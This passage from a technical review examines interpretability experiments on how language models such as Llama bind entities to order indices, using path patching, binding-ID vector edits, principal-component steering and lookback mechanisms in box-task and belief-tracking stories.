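There is stronger evidence that the structure readers contribute something, though it is unclear what. Path patching selected them for their effect on the position detectors before anyone named them, and accuracy falls somewhat without them.

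These five heads may carry the order index even if the position test doesn't show it. If other components also mark the label as belonging to the first statement, most of the signal still indicates "first" after these heads are changed to "third".

The result also depends heavily on which token the patched outputs come from, because the structure readers act at a label in the list. In the example above, the alternate question is about Box W, in the third statement. If the patch takes these heads' outputs at "W" and inserts them at "H" in the original prompt, "third" replaces "first" and the test is fair. If it takes them from the same token position as "H", they come from "A", which is also in the first statement. The patch would then change nothing, even if these heads carried only the order index. The problem is worse in the label test, because the label in the alternate question doesn't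 appear earlier, so there is no corresponding token to take the outputs from.

Another possibility is that these heads carry something that none of the tests covers, such as the relation between object and box. "The clock is in Box R" and "the clock is not in Box R" have the same object, label and order index, but a head that attends to the whole statement could encode the difference.

In newer work, Tang and colleagues used prompts in which a box could hold one object from the initial list and another added by a later sentence, such as "Put the watch into Box 1". They traced a circuit for each object and found that the two circuits shared hardly any Group D heads. They then patched one group at a time from one circuit into the other and checked whether the right objects were still among the model's top two predictions. This was true most often for Group D. Tang and colleagues infer that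 the Group D heads do the same job in both circuits, which is to bind objects to box labels.

The first half of that inference is well supported, because two sets of heads that can replace each other probably have similar functions. But the experiment doesn't show what their outputs contain, so we can't tell from it whether "binding" here means writing an order index, a trace of the object or something else. The experiment also used a different model, with nearly twice as many parameters.

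### What "position" means

When the statements are of equal length, the position test can't distinguish order index from token position. Prakash and colleagues therefore ran eleven further tests on the five position transmitters in the mask. In ten, they changed the alternate prompt, kept the original prompt the same, and checked whether the patch still led to the predicted answer. In the remaining test, they changed only the predicted answer.

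In their examples, the objects in the original list are, in order, document, pot, magnet, game, bill, cross and map.

| Change to the alternate prompt | Predicted answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Filler clause before the list | object with the same order index | 0.35 |
| Filler clause after the list | same | 0.34 |
| Extra words between the queried object and its box | same | 0.38 |
| No commas between statements | same | 0.38 |
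| Comma after every object | same | 0.36 |
| Extra statement at the end | same | 0.31 |
| Extra statement at the start | order index without the new statement | 0.25 |
| Three extra boxes mentioned before the queried statement | order index without those boxes | 0.20 |
| Queried statement negated ("is not in") | same order index | 0.18 |
| Queried statement reversed ("Box C contains the disk") | same order index | 0.16 |
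| None | object in the next statement | 0.16 |

(For the commas after every object, the printed example gives the fifth object as the predicted answer, although the question concerns the fourth. This is probably a misprint, because an answer that is off by one statement scores only 0.16 in the last test.)

If the researchers drew the queried statements of the two prompts independently, a patch with no effect would score about 0.14, the chance level, because the predicted answer would match the original answer one time in seven. Prakash and colleagues report a spread of 0.01 or 0.02 for each score. They call it a variance, but it is about the size of the standard deviation expected with 500 prompts. If it is a standard deviation, the differences among the top five rows are mostly noise, but the gap between them and the bottom rows is not.

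The five highest scores come from changes that move tokens without adding boxes or statements, which are the tests that separate order from token position. The filler clause, "there are a bunch of boxes containing objects", is nine tokens long if each word and the comma count as one. Adding it before the list moves the third object from token 16 to token 25. If the transmitters passed on the number 25, the value fetchers would attend to the fourth statement of the original prompt. But the model still names the third object about as often as with the other fillers.

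A model that counted tokens backwards from the end of the prompt would pass this test, because filler at the start doesn't change the distance between the object and the end. Filler after the list does change that distance, so such a model should have trouble with it, but the score there is 0.34, practically the same. The two results are evidence against a plain token count in either direction, and controls on token position in the hidden states support the same conclusion.

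Prakash and colleagues conclude that redundant text does not affect what the transmitters carry. This implies that the ordinary position test, which has no redundant text, gives a similar score.

An extra statement at the start lowers the score to 0.25. In the printed example, the alternate prompt has eight statements and the question concerns the fifth. But the predicted answer is "game", the fourth object in the original list, as if the added statement didn't count. A model that counts statements from the start would pass along "fifth" and answer "bill". This test scores that answer as a failure, so counting from the start predicts a low score.

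It is less clear why the score isn't even lower than 0.25. A model that counted from the end would answer "game", which is fourth from last, like the queried object in the alternate prompt. But "game" is also next to "bill", and the model may sometimes retrieve the fourth object instead of the fifth. The last row of the table gives an idea of how common such near misses are. There the alternate prompt was ordinary, the predicted answer was one statement too late, and the score was only 0.16. If near misses in the other direction are no more common, they can't account for the 0.25, and part of what the transmitters carry may depend on the distance from the end. The 0.31 for an extra statement at the end would fit this too, since it changes every object's distance from the end, but the difference from 0.34 is too small to mean much.

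The three extra boxes work in a similar way. In the example, a clause just before the fourth statement mentions Boxes PP, BB and AA, with nothing in them. The predicted answer is again the fourth object. If the model counts every box, the queried statement becomes the seventh and the answer should be "map". If it counts the clause as one more statement, the answer should be "bill". The score of 0.20 suggests that the extra boxes disturb the count, but it doesn't show which of these happens.

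Negating or reversing the statement doesn't change the number or order of the statements, so neither change should affect a bare order index. Yet the scores fall nearly to chance. Prakash and colleagues take this to suggest that the model also encodes how the object and the box are related. They speculate that it numbers the object-box pairs from the start of the text and stores the relation's meaning with the number.

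A low score on the reversed statement may show only that the model found the answer in a different way in the alternate run. The reversed statement has the same wording as the question, which allows the copying shortcut that the usual word order prevents. The model may then not need the order index at all, and the transmitters may have little to pass on. The object also comes after its label, so no head acting at the label in the list can have read the object.

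The negated statement also leaves the question about Box G without a right answer if no other statement mentions that box. A model that understood that the wheel is not in Box G would have no reason to point to the wheel. A better test would use another relation that still establishes what the box contains, such as "the wheel is inside Box G" or "someone put the wheel in Box G". If the score stayed near 0.35 with these and fell only with the negation, the relation's meaning would matter. If it fell with all of them, the heads might depend on the exact wording.

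The best of these scores is only 0.38, so in 62% of cases the model named something other than what the order index predicted. Limits of the model and the patch explain some of this shortfall. Llama-7B has an accuracy of only 0.66 on the ordinary task, so even a perfect transfer of "third" would probably not score much higher than that. The patch also changes only five heads, while the other two transmitters, and possibly heads outside the circuit, still supply the original order index. But part of the shortfall may also reflect signals other than order, since later experiments with longer lists found competing signals that models use alongside it.

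The wrong answers would help tell these explanations apart, but the published scores include only the predicted answers. If the model mostly stuck to "magnet", the answer to the original question, the patch was too weak to override the remaining heads. If it mostly named neighbours of the predicted object, the order index is imprecise. In the test with the extra statement at the start, how often the model answered "bill" would show directly whether it counts from the beginning of the list.

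## Editing the order index inside hidden states

Patching a head replaces everything the head writes at a token, so a change in the answer could come from any part of its output. If order is one component of a hidden state, researchers can make a finer edit by changing only that component with simple arithmetic, then check whether the model's answer changes to another object.

### Binding IDs

Feng and Stein​hardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, asked how a model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. Given "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", it has to answer "Paris" for Alice and "Bangkok" for Bob. They proposed that the model tags both members of a pair with the same binding ID, an abstract mark that doesn't depend on the words. The hidden states at "Bob" would contain the name and the second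 ID, and those at "Thailand" would contain the country and the same ID. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with the matching ID.

If this is right, the hidden states at a country contain an ID but nothing about the person who lives there. Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. To test it, they ran Llama-30B on a second prompt with other names and countries, then replaced the hidden states at "France" with those at the second prompt's first country, keeping the rest of the list fixed. When asked about Alice, the model now favoured the new country's capital, and its answer about Bob stayed the same. If the copied hidden states had contained the name of the new country's resident, replacing them should have broken the link with Alice. When the researchers also replaced the hidden states at "Alice", the model linked the new name to the new country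 and had no clear preference when asked about Alice.

The proposal also implies position independence, meaning that the model finds the country by its ID and not by its place in the prompt. Llama applies token positions only when it rotates queries and keys, so researchers can change the position that later tokens use when attending to a finished hidden state. Feng and Steinhardt shifted the positions of the two names in small steps until they had swapped, and then did the same with the countries. If the model matched names to countries by position, the answers should have swapped too. Moving the names had almost no effect. Moving the countries had a small effect, which favoured whichever country came later, regardless of which person the question was about. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias because a correction that ignores the pairing can remove it.

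This result doesn't count against retrieval by order, because the test moves hidden states only after the model has computed them. If the model encodes "second" in the hidden state at "Thailand" while reading the list, that information moves with the hidden state. Feng and Steinhardt themselves number the IDs by the pairs' place in the list. Their position test therefore can't distinguish an order index from an arbitrary tag that the model happens to assign in sequence.

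Feng and Steinhardt then edited the IDs directly. Suppose the hidden state at a country is the sum f(a) + b(k), where f(a) represents country a and b(k) is the vector for the k-th ID. Subtracting the average hidden state at first countries from the average at second countries then cancels the f(a) terms and leaves b(2) − b(1). They estimated this difference from 500 samples, added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the two IDs. They could do the same with the names. The table gives the model's accuracy, measured against the original pairs.

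| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A model guessing at random between the two countries would score about 0.50, so scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Exchanging both sets of IDs restores the original pairs, as expected, and random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 0.97 or higher.

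Two further results make the IDs look more like an order index. In Llama-13B, Feng and Steinhardt gave the pairs new IDs by mixing the measured vectors in various proportions. The model confused pairs with similar IDs but distinguished pairs whose IDs were far enough apart, so the IDs seem to lie on a continuous scale. The vectors also worked across tasks. One task used sentences in which Alice and Bob live in the capitals of France and Thailand "respectively", so only the matching order links each person to a country. Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs in ordinary three-pair prompts, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then inserted vectors from the "respectively" sentences. Accuracy rose to 0.87, compared with 0.88 for vectors from the ordinary prompts.

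Models don't always bind this way. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, a multiple-choice task that assigned letters to the options "Negative" and "Positive". They could change which letter went with which option by taking a prompt with different letter assignments and copying over only its hidden states at the end of the word "Negative" and the space after it. The word and its place in the list were the same in both prompts, so those hidden states must have contained the letter itself.

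### A direction that follows order

Dai and colleagues found their direction for order in the hidden states at the label in the question, the token where the position detectors act. They ran Llama2-7B on 1,000 prompts of the box task and stored the hidden state at that label in every layer. For each layer, they stacked these vectors as rows of a matrix and applied principal component analysis. This method uses no information about order; it finds the direction along which the rows differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ most, and so on.

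The first two principal components reduce each hidden state of some 4,000 numbers to a point on a plane. In the middle layers, most clearly around layer 8, the points were sorted by order index along one direction. In other layers they were mixed. Partial least squares, which uses the order indices to find the direction that best predicts them, did about as well as the first principal component. So these hidden states differed mainly by order index.

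To test whether the model uses this direction, Dai and colleagues edited the hidden state along it. They always started from a question about the first box and applied

x* = x + αBᵀ(Bx + βv)

- x is the original hidden state at the label in the question, and x* is the edited one.
- B is a matrix with the two components as its rows, so Bx gives the two coordinates of x on the plane. (The paper describes them as columns, but the formula only works with rows.)
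- v is the size of one step along the first component, and β is the number of steps, from 0 to 6.
- Bᵀ turns the two coordinates back into a vector of full length.
- α scales the whole change.

Dai and colleagues edited layer 8 with v = 2.5 and α = 3, and kept the second component's term fixed. Because the components are at right angles and have length one, the first coordinate, p, becomes (1 + α)p + αβv, or 4p + 7.5β. Each increase of one in β therefore adds 7.5. The formula as printed also multiplies the original coordinate by four, even when β is zero, so it doesn't purely shift the hidden state along the scale. The part of the hidden state at right angles to both components stays the same.

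In one prompt, the boxes contain coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order, and the question asks about the first box. Without the edit, the model answers "coffee". An edit of one step changes the answer to "stone", and an edit of two steps changes it to "map". The table continues this example and adds another.

| Objects in the list | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
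|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch, meat | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |
| letter, boot, fan, crown, guitar, bag, watch | boot | fan | crown | guitar | watch | watch |

In the first example, three steps should lead to "coat", but the model repeats "map" and then skips to "string". Dai and colleagues' explanation is that each order index covers a range of values along the direction instead of a single point. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the coordinate starts at 0 and each step adds 7.5, and that values from 12 to 23 count as "third", values from 23 to 29 as "fourth" and values from 29 to 36 as "fifth". Two steps lead to 15 and three to 22.5, both of which count as "third". The fourth step leads to 30 and skips the narrow range for "fourth".

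The same pattern holds on average. As the number of steps grows, the original object's score falls, while the score of every other object rises to a peak and then declines. An object's score peaks when the number of steps roughly equals its distance from the first object. With three steps, for example, the fourth object gains most and becomes the most common answer. Dai and colleagues found this in the box task and in five similar datasets, in which people sell, apply, move, bring or push things.

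They also replaced the equal steps with measured ones. They averaged the coordinates of labels with a given order index, subtracted the average for first labels, and added the difference to the hidden state. This version gave similar results without assuming equally wide ranges or multiplying the original coordinate.

These edits are more specific than patching a transmitter from another prompt, because they use nothing from a second run. The same few numbers lead to "map" in one prompt and "fan" in another, so the edit must make the model retrieve a different object from the list rather than supply the object itself. A random disturbance might also produce wrong answers, but it would be unlikely to produce the objects in list order. However, Dai and colleagues only moved the first box's label along the scale, so the experiment doesn't show whether a question about the last box can be moved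 back as easily.

### Controls for token position

Dai and colleagues considered whether their edit changes a stored token position and the model then picks whatever object is near that position.

The measurements with filler words and repeated dummy statements, described earlier, are evidence against the direction encoding token position. The dummy statements also rule out the possibility that it encodes the number of statements. Each dummy is as long as a real statement, so two boxes at the same token position also have the same number of statements before them, yet their values on the direction differed. These values seem to depend on the number of different boxes mentioned so far.

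Those are only measurements, but Dai and colleagues also repeated the edit as a control, with a long run of "ah, ah, ..." inserted after the first statement. This pushed all the other statements beyond the original list's token positions. If one step changed the stored position from that of the first label to the old position of the second, it would now point to an "ah", and the model should no longer answer with the second object. The edit worked about as well as before. This is the best evidence in the study that the model uses the direction as an order index.

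The edit also worked in Llama3-8B, where Dai and colleagues applied it at layer 10 with v = 0.65 and α = 2, so each step adds 1.3 to the coordinate. Hidden states in different models can have different scales, so the smaller step doesn't mean that Llama3-8B is more sensitive to the edit. Dai and colleagues got similar results in Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which come from other model families, and in the arithmetic model FLoat-7B.

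### Order without a relation

A model can use an order index to retrieve the content of a box even if the index doesn't represent that the object is *in* the box. Dai and colleagues tested this with texts that mention objects and boxes in the usual order without relating them, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The correlation between the values for the objects and the values for the boxes mentioned with them was only slightly lower than in ordinary prompts. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and contains at most a little information about the relation.

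If so, the model has to get information from elsewhere about whether an object is in a box, is not in it, or merely appears beside it. This may be relevant to a result from Prakash and colleagues, in which negating the statements left the order unchanged but reduced the transfer nearly to chance. But Dai and colleagues measured the hidden states for the unrelated texts without editing them, so we don't know whether the model would use the index there.

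They also put seven objects into two, three or five boxes. The fourth object might then be in the second box, so a count of objects would no longer match a count of boxes. Along the direction, objects still tended to lie closer to their own box than to others, and this distance identified the right pairs much better than distances along other components. An object's value may depend on its box, or both values may simply rise through the text, so that an object and a box from the same part of the list have similar values.

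### What writes and reads the index

Dai and colleagues analysed only the question part of the prompt. They did not show how the model encodes order while reading the list, or how this affects the hidden state at the label in the question. They also did not identify a circuit that writes or reads the direction. They tested only questions that name a box and ask for its object, not the reverse.

The position detectors (layers 1 to 13 in Llama-7B) and the transmitters (layers 11 to 19) are obvious candidates for writing and copying the order index. Edits in Llama2-7B had the most effect in layers 7 to 15. This would make sense if the index builds up at the label over the early layers and the transmitters then copy it to the last token, after which a change at the label is too late to affect the answer. But Llama2-7B was trained separately from Llama-7B, and the overlap in layers doesn't prove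 that the detectors write along this direction.

Later work looks more closely at the reading side, where a query has to match a key. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) compares two keys for the same query, one that shares a chosen feature with it and one that doesn't, with everything else held constant. The method averages the products of query and key entries in each case and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is the part of the interaction that depends on the match, and it gives the feature's directions in both queries and keys.

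Researchers first tested this method on a small attention head trained on data with two known features. When they swapped the coordinates of two keys along the directions for both features, all the attention moved from one token to the other. Swapping along random directions moved much less. They then used the method to locate directions for binding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers must define the feature in advance, so the method can't by itself show that the model uses the feature as they defined it.

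Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used prompts in which two boxes swap contents. Editing the binding IDs inside the queries and keys of selected heads redirected attention to the corresponding object. In two Gemma models, the IDs were clear in both queries and keys, but in Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B they were mainly in the keys. This makes it more plausible that tokens in the list carry their own marks for the query to match, which path patching in Llama-7B may have missed.

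### Texts with several relations

In the box task, an object's position in the order, such as "third", is enough to identify it. But suppose a text gives four cities for each of several people: where they were born, where they live, one they love and one they dislike. If a question is about the second person, there are still four cities to choose from. Feng and Steinhardt had tried statements with three linked terms, such as a name, a country and a hobby, but they kept one term the same in every statement, so a single ID could still distinguish the statements.

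In their 2026 work on the cell-based representation, Dai and colleagues propose that models use two indices here, one for the entity and one for the relation. If the text introduces birthplace first and current home second, the second person's current home has entity index two and relation index two. The index pairs form a grid, with each city in one cell.

To test this in Llama3-8B-Instruct, they wrote descriptions of three entities with four relations each, on five topics, and had GPT-4o-mini turn them into short stories. This time they examined the tokens in the text, such as the names of the cities, instead of the question. Partial least squares predicted both indices almost perfectly from a few directions in layer 15, and the hidden states formed a grid-like pattern when plotted along the first two.

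Then they moved a city's hidden state across this plane and recorded the city's score as the answer to its own question. The score was highest in the cell that matched the city's indices and decreased smoothly with distance from that cell. Disturbing the hidden states along these directions sharply reduced accuracy, while similar disturbances along random directions made little difference.

The questions took the one-example form described earlier, such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to". Dai and colleagues propose that the model takes the relation index from "Perm", Sean's current home, and the entity index from "Jose", then combines them at the last token. Raising the relation index by one at the example city lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer for the next relation. Changing the entity index at the queried name, or either index at the last token, likewise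 lowered the original answer's score and raised that of the answer matching the new index. The published scores don't show how often the model's answer changed.

A model could also number all the cities in one sequence, so that the second person's current home would be the sixth city in the text. Dai and colleagues shuffled the order of the relations for the second and third entities but not for the first. This changed the cities' places in the sequence without changing the order in which the relations first appeared. The results don't fit a single running count, because the grid kept its overall shape, directions learnt from the shuffled texts still predicted the indices in the original ones fairly well, and the edits had the same kind of effect.

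One index can still be enough when it identifies the answer. In the test texts that used each relation only once, a single direction predicted most of what the two indices describe. The box task is even simpler, with one relation throughout and one object per box. The cell-based account therefore extends the earlier result.

The relation index, however, is less purely ordinal. When a text said that someone works as a coach, serves as an editor, and hates or dislikes two other jobs, the jobs under relations with similar meanings lay closer together. Dai and colleagues also report that the directions encode only rank, because they could predict sequences such as 1, 3, 9, 27 nearly as well as 1, 2, 3, 4. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a linear method with several directions available can assign almost any numbers to a handful of well-separated groups.

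It is also uncertain how far the same grid applies across topics. Directions learnt on one topic often predicted the indices poorly on another. The predictions improved when Dai and colleagues added a correction vector, the average difference between the two topics' hidden states. But they computed a separate vector for each cell, so choosing the right one requires already knowing the indices it should help predict.

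In another test, Tulu-2-13B received prompts stating where a nurse and a CEO live and whether the person living in each place is male or female. When the facts went against the stereotype, the model answered direct questions correctly only about 56% of the time. Predicting the entity index from the hidden state at "female" gave the right person in 94% of cases. Other influences can evidently override an index the model has represented correctly.

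Dai and colleagues also searched for attention heads that bring the two indices to the last token. They patched one head at a time from a prompt with a different relation index and found a few with large effects, mostly in the middle layers. Mean-ablating these heads in Llama3-8B-Instruct reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. They did not trace the connections between these heads or work out how the model assigns the indices.

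## The same two-step lookup in Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 405B

Most of the experiments described so far used models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and lists of short, similar statements. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) report that two much larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, also use an order index to answer questions about short stories. Four of these researchers had worked on the Llama-7B circuit, so the paper extends that study and is not an independent replication.

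### Stories about two people

In each story, two people each fill a container with a drink. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is "coffee". The paper calls the container the object and the drink its state, but we use "container" and "drink" here because "object" meant the thing inside the box in the box task.

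Prakash and colleagues wrote the stories to study how models keep track of beliefs. Their prompt says that people have beliefs only about what they did or saw, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the model should answer "unknown", because Carla filled the cup and the story doesn't say that Bob saw her do it. The model therefore has to check that the person and the container belong to the same event. (Other stories state who can see whom, and the model seems to use an additional lookup for that.)

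The stories follow fixed templates, filled in from lists of 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of the questions correctly when the story didn't mention who could see whom. Prakash and colleagues discarded the cases it got wrong and ran each patching experiment on 80 pairs of prompts.

Unlike the object in the box task, the drink comes last in its statement, so the hidden state at "coffee" can contain information about both Carla and the cup.

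### Pointer, address and payload

Prakash and colleagues describe the model's method as a series of lookbacks. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores one copy, the address, at an earlier token alongside other information called the payload, and the other copy, the pointer, at a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head copies the payload to the later token.

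In the attention formula, the pointer goes into the query q, the address into the key kⱼ and the payload into the value vⱼ. The pointer and the address are copies of the same information, but the lookup also needs the head's learnt matrices to turn them into a matching query and key.

This arrangement suits a model that processes text from left to right. The story comes before the question, so the model processes "beer" and "coffee" before the question determines which one it needs. It can mark both drinks with addresses, then retrieve one when the question arrives.

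For the question about Carla's cup, the proposed method has two steps:

1. **Binding lookback.** The hidden state at "coffee" holds the order indices of Carla and the cup, both "second", as its address. Its payload is the order index of the drink, which is also "second". The question supplies the order indices of Carla and the cup to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the last token receives the drink's order index.
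2. **Answer lookback.** The drink's order index now serves as the pointer. It matches the same order index at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself.

The payload of the binding lookback becomes the pointer of the answer lookback. Prakash and colleagues compare this to a double pointer in C, a stored location that leads to another stored location.

The two-step lookup is roundabout because both lookbacks lead to the same token. A simpler model would find "coffee" once, through the order indices of Carla and the cup, and copy the word immediately. Evidence for the two-step lookup therefore has to show that the last token holds an order index before it holds the word, and that this index is the drink's own.

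### An answer that fits neither prompt

The most informative experiment uses two prompts with the same question but different stories.

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First event | Bob, bottle, beer | Carla, cup, tea |
| Second event | Carla, cup, coffee | Bob, bottle, water |
| Question | Carla's cup | Carla's cup |
| Correct answer | coffee | tea |

Prakash and colleagues ran the model on the second prompt and saved every layer's hidden state at the last token, the colon after "Answer". They then ran the original prompt and replaced the hidden state at its last token with the saved state from the same layer, one layer at a time.

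If the stored hidden state contains the word the model has retrieved, the answer should change to "tea". If it contains the names "Carla" and "cup", the answer should stay "coffee", because both questions contain the same names. But if it contains the order index "first", the model should answer with the first drink in the original story, "beer". That answer would be wrong for both prompts, and "beer" doesn't occur in the second one, so the patch can't have supplied the word.

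When Prakash and colleagues patched layers 34 to 52 of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the model nearly always answered "beer", or its counterpart in the other stories. When they patched layers after 56, it nearly always answered "tea". The model therefore seems to keep an order index at the last token through the middle layers and replace it with the word somewhere between layers 52 and 56.

This test uses the same logic as the position test in Llama-7B, but the result is far clearer than in the Llama-7B follow-up tests, where the best score was 0.38. Differences in method help explain the gap. The patch in the 70B model replaces the whole hidden state at the last token instead of the output of five heads. The larger model also had two drinks to choose from instead of seven objects, and it had already answered the test prompts correctly. With 80 cases, even a perfect score would be consistent with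 a true failure rate of up to about 4%, but that hardly affects the conclusion.

The templates keep the first drink at about the same token position in both prompts, so these stories alone can't rule out that the last token holds a token position instead of an order index. Prakash and colleagues also ran the experiment on BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. In one pair, the original story mentions oat milk and then almond milk, and the correct answer is "almond milk". The second prompt tells an unrelated story whose correct answer, "thrilling plot", is the first of two possible answers. Patching layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", and patching after layer 59 made it answer "thrilling plot". This favours an order index, because a token position from one story would be unlikely to lead to the right phrase in another. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM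 evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat all their experiments on those stories.

### How much of the hidden state carries the index

Prakash and colleagues also looked for the part of the hidden state that produces these effects. From 500 stored hidden states they computed singular vectors, which are directions at right angles to one another, much like principal components. They then selected the directions they needed with the masking method from the Llama-7B study. If the columns of a matrix V are the selected directions, the patched hidden state is

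h* = VVᵀh₂ + (I − VVᵀ)h₁

Here h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states from the original and second prompts, and I is the identity matrix. The first term inserts the component of h₂ along the selected directions, and the second term keeps the rest of h₁.

Each hidden state in the 70B model has 8,192 dimensions. Twenty directions were enough to transfer the order index, and 33 were enough to transfer the word. An earlier version of the paper gives 9 and 30, so the exact counts are uncertain, but in both versions they are less than 1% of the total.

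The directions found with one set of stories didn't transfer to the other. In BigToM the last token also encoded the order index of the right answer, but along markedly different directions. Feng and Steinhardt, by contrast, could insert binding vectors from one kind of sentence into another with almost no loss of accuracy. The large model may use the same method in both sets of stories but encode the index differently, and we don't know what determines the encoding.

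### Where the order indices come from

The binding lookback works only if the hidden state at each drink contains the order indices that the question points to. Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second prompt that describes the same events in reverse order. In it, Carla fills the cup with coffee, and then Bob fills the bottle with beer. The answer to the question about Carla's cup is "coffee" in both prompts.

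They replaced the hidden state at "beer" in the original prompt, where it is the first drink, with the one from the second prompt, where it is the second drink. They did the same with "coffee". The word order stays the same, but the hidden states now mark "beer" as part of the second event and "coffee" as part of the first. The original question still points to the second event, so the model should answer "beer". If the hidden states instead held the names of each drink's person and container, the swap should not change the answer, because coffee belongs to Carla and the cup in both prompts.

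Patching layers 33 to 38 made the model give the predicted answer most reliably. Patching much earlier layers has no such effect, presumably because the drinks' tokens haven't yet collected the order indices and still collect the original ones after the patch.

The fading of the effect after layer 38 is harder to explain. On the proposed account, the answer lookback uses an order index at the same token to find the word, but not until about layer 52, so exchanging the hidden states at layer 45 should still lead the model to "beer". Either the answer lookback uses an address that this patch doesn't move, or some other part of the account needs revising.

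Prakash and colleagues also traced the order indices back to the people and containers. They gave "Carla" and "cup" hidden states from a prompt in which they come first, and gave "Bob" and "bottle" hidden states from one in which they come second. They kept the hidden states at the two drinks fixed. The question about Carla's cup now pointed to the first event, and the model answered "beer". This worked in layers 20 to 34.

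Keeping the drinks fixed was essential because otherwise "coffee" picks up the new order indices of Carla and the cup. The pointer and the address then change together and still match, so the model should keep answering "coffee". The model's behaviour agreed with this prediction too, which is good evidence that both copies come from the same source.

The "unknown" answers made it possible to change one index at a time. Suppose Carla fills a cup with tea and then Bob fills a bottle with water. If asked what Carla believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "unknown", because the question pairs the first person with the second container. Prakash and colleagues replaced the hidden state at "Carla" in this question with one from a prompt in which Carla comes second. The answer changed to "water", as if the question had been about Bob. In a question about Bob and the cup, a similar change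 to the container also turned "unknown" into "water". So the model uses the order indices of both the person and the container. The published pseudocode doesn't show how the model arrives at "unknown" when no address matches.

These experiments don't settle whether the last token receives the drink's own index. In the stories used here, the second person always fills the second container with the second drink, so all three have the same order index. At layers 34 to 52, the last token might still hold the indices of the person and the container, and the model might use them to fetch the word directly. The fading after layer 38 suggests that something at the drinks' tokens has already been used by then, which is consistent with a separate binding lookback, but the layers alone don't show what the last token received.

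A story that introduces the drinks in a different order from the people and containers would be a more direct test. Suppose Bob takes a bottle and Carla takes a cup, then coffee goes into the cup and beer goes into the bottle. Carla and the cup are still second, but coffee is now the first drink. Patching the last token from this story into another would show whether it carries "second", from the person and the container, or "first", from the drink. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence that the models retrieve a word by an order index is much stronger than the evidence that a separate step fetches the drink's own index.

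### Llama-3.1-405B

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct has nearly six times as many parameters as the 70B model. Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching experiments on it with the same kinds of prompt pairs, again using 80 pairs per experiment. They report in an appendix that the results indicate the same mechanism, in which the order indices pass from the people and containers to the drinks and the last token, and the last token holds a pointer before it holds the word.

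Because computing resources were limited, the experiments on Llama-3.1 405B patched only whole hidden states and didn't include a search for the directions involved. The experiment with beer, coffee and tea doesn't depend on that search, since even a whole hidden state from the second prompt can't supply the word "beer". The 405B results therefore support retrieval by an order index, but not the claim that the index occupies only a small part of the hidden state. They also rely on the same stories, so they can't show whether the drink has its own index.

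### Comparison with the Llama-7B circuit

On their project page, Prakash and colleagues say that the Llama-7B study had already found something similar to the answer lookback. The two accounts agree well about the end of the process but less well about the beginning.

| Function | Llama-7B, box task | Llama-3-70B-Instruct, stories |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order index that belongs to the question | position detectors, layers 1–13 | indices of person and container, then binding lookback; drinks' tokens matter most at layers 33–38 |
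| Hold the order index at the last token | position transmitters supply it, layers 11–19 | layers 34–52 |
| Use it to retrieve the word | value fetchers, layers 14–29 | between layers 52 and 56 |

The pointer at the last token corresponds to what the position transmitters carry, and the answer lookback corresponds to what the value fetchers do. In both models, the answer word travels directly from its own token to the last one. Prakash and colleagues showed this in the 70B model by replacing a drink in the story, restoring the original drink's hidden state, and tracing the effect through the layers.

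The layer numbers aren't directly comparable, because Llama-7B has 32 layers and the 70B model has 80, and because the table gives the locations of individual heads for one model and the layers where patching has an effect for the other. But in both models, the order index reaches the last token before the word does.

The earlier steps differ because the tasks differ. In the stories, the model must first use "Carla" in the question to find the order index of "Carla" in the story. The pseudocode treats this as a simple lookup by name, which is the closest counterpart to what the position detectors do. The binding lookback then combines two indices to find a third. Llama-7B has no obvious counterpart to the binding lookback, and the box task doesn't require one, since the box label alone identifies the statement.

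Prakash and colleagues examined the 70B model's weights to see which heads could read the order index at the last token. For each head, they projected the query matrix onto the directions they had found for the index and measured the size of the result. A large value means those directions strongly influence where the head attends. They did the same with the value matrices and the directions for the word. Heads in the later layers aligned best with these directions, as expected if they perform the answer lookback. But weights show only what a head could use, and the researchers didn't remove these heads to see whether the answers depend on them. They also didn't match individual heads between the two models, so the 70B model may have recognisable groups of transmitters and value fetchers, or it may divide the same work among its heads differently.

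Because the experiments cover only correct answers, they explain how the 70B model retrieves a drink when it succeeds, but not why it fails in the other 4.3% of cases. An order index might be missing or point to the wrong event, or the model might retrieve the right word and then give another answer.

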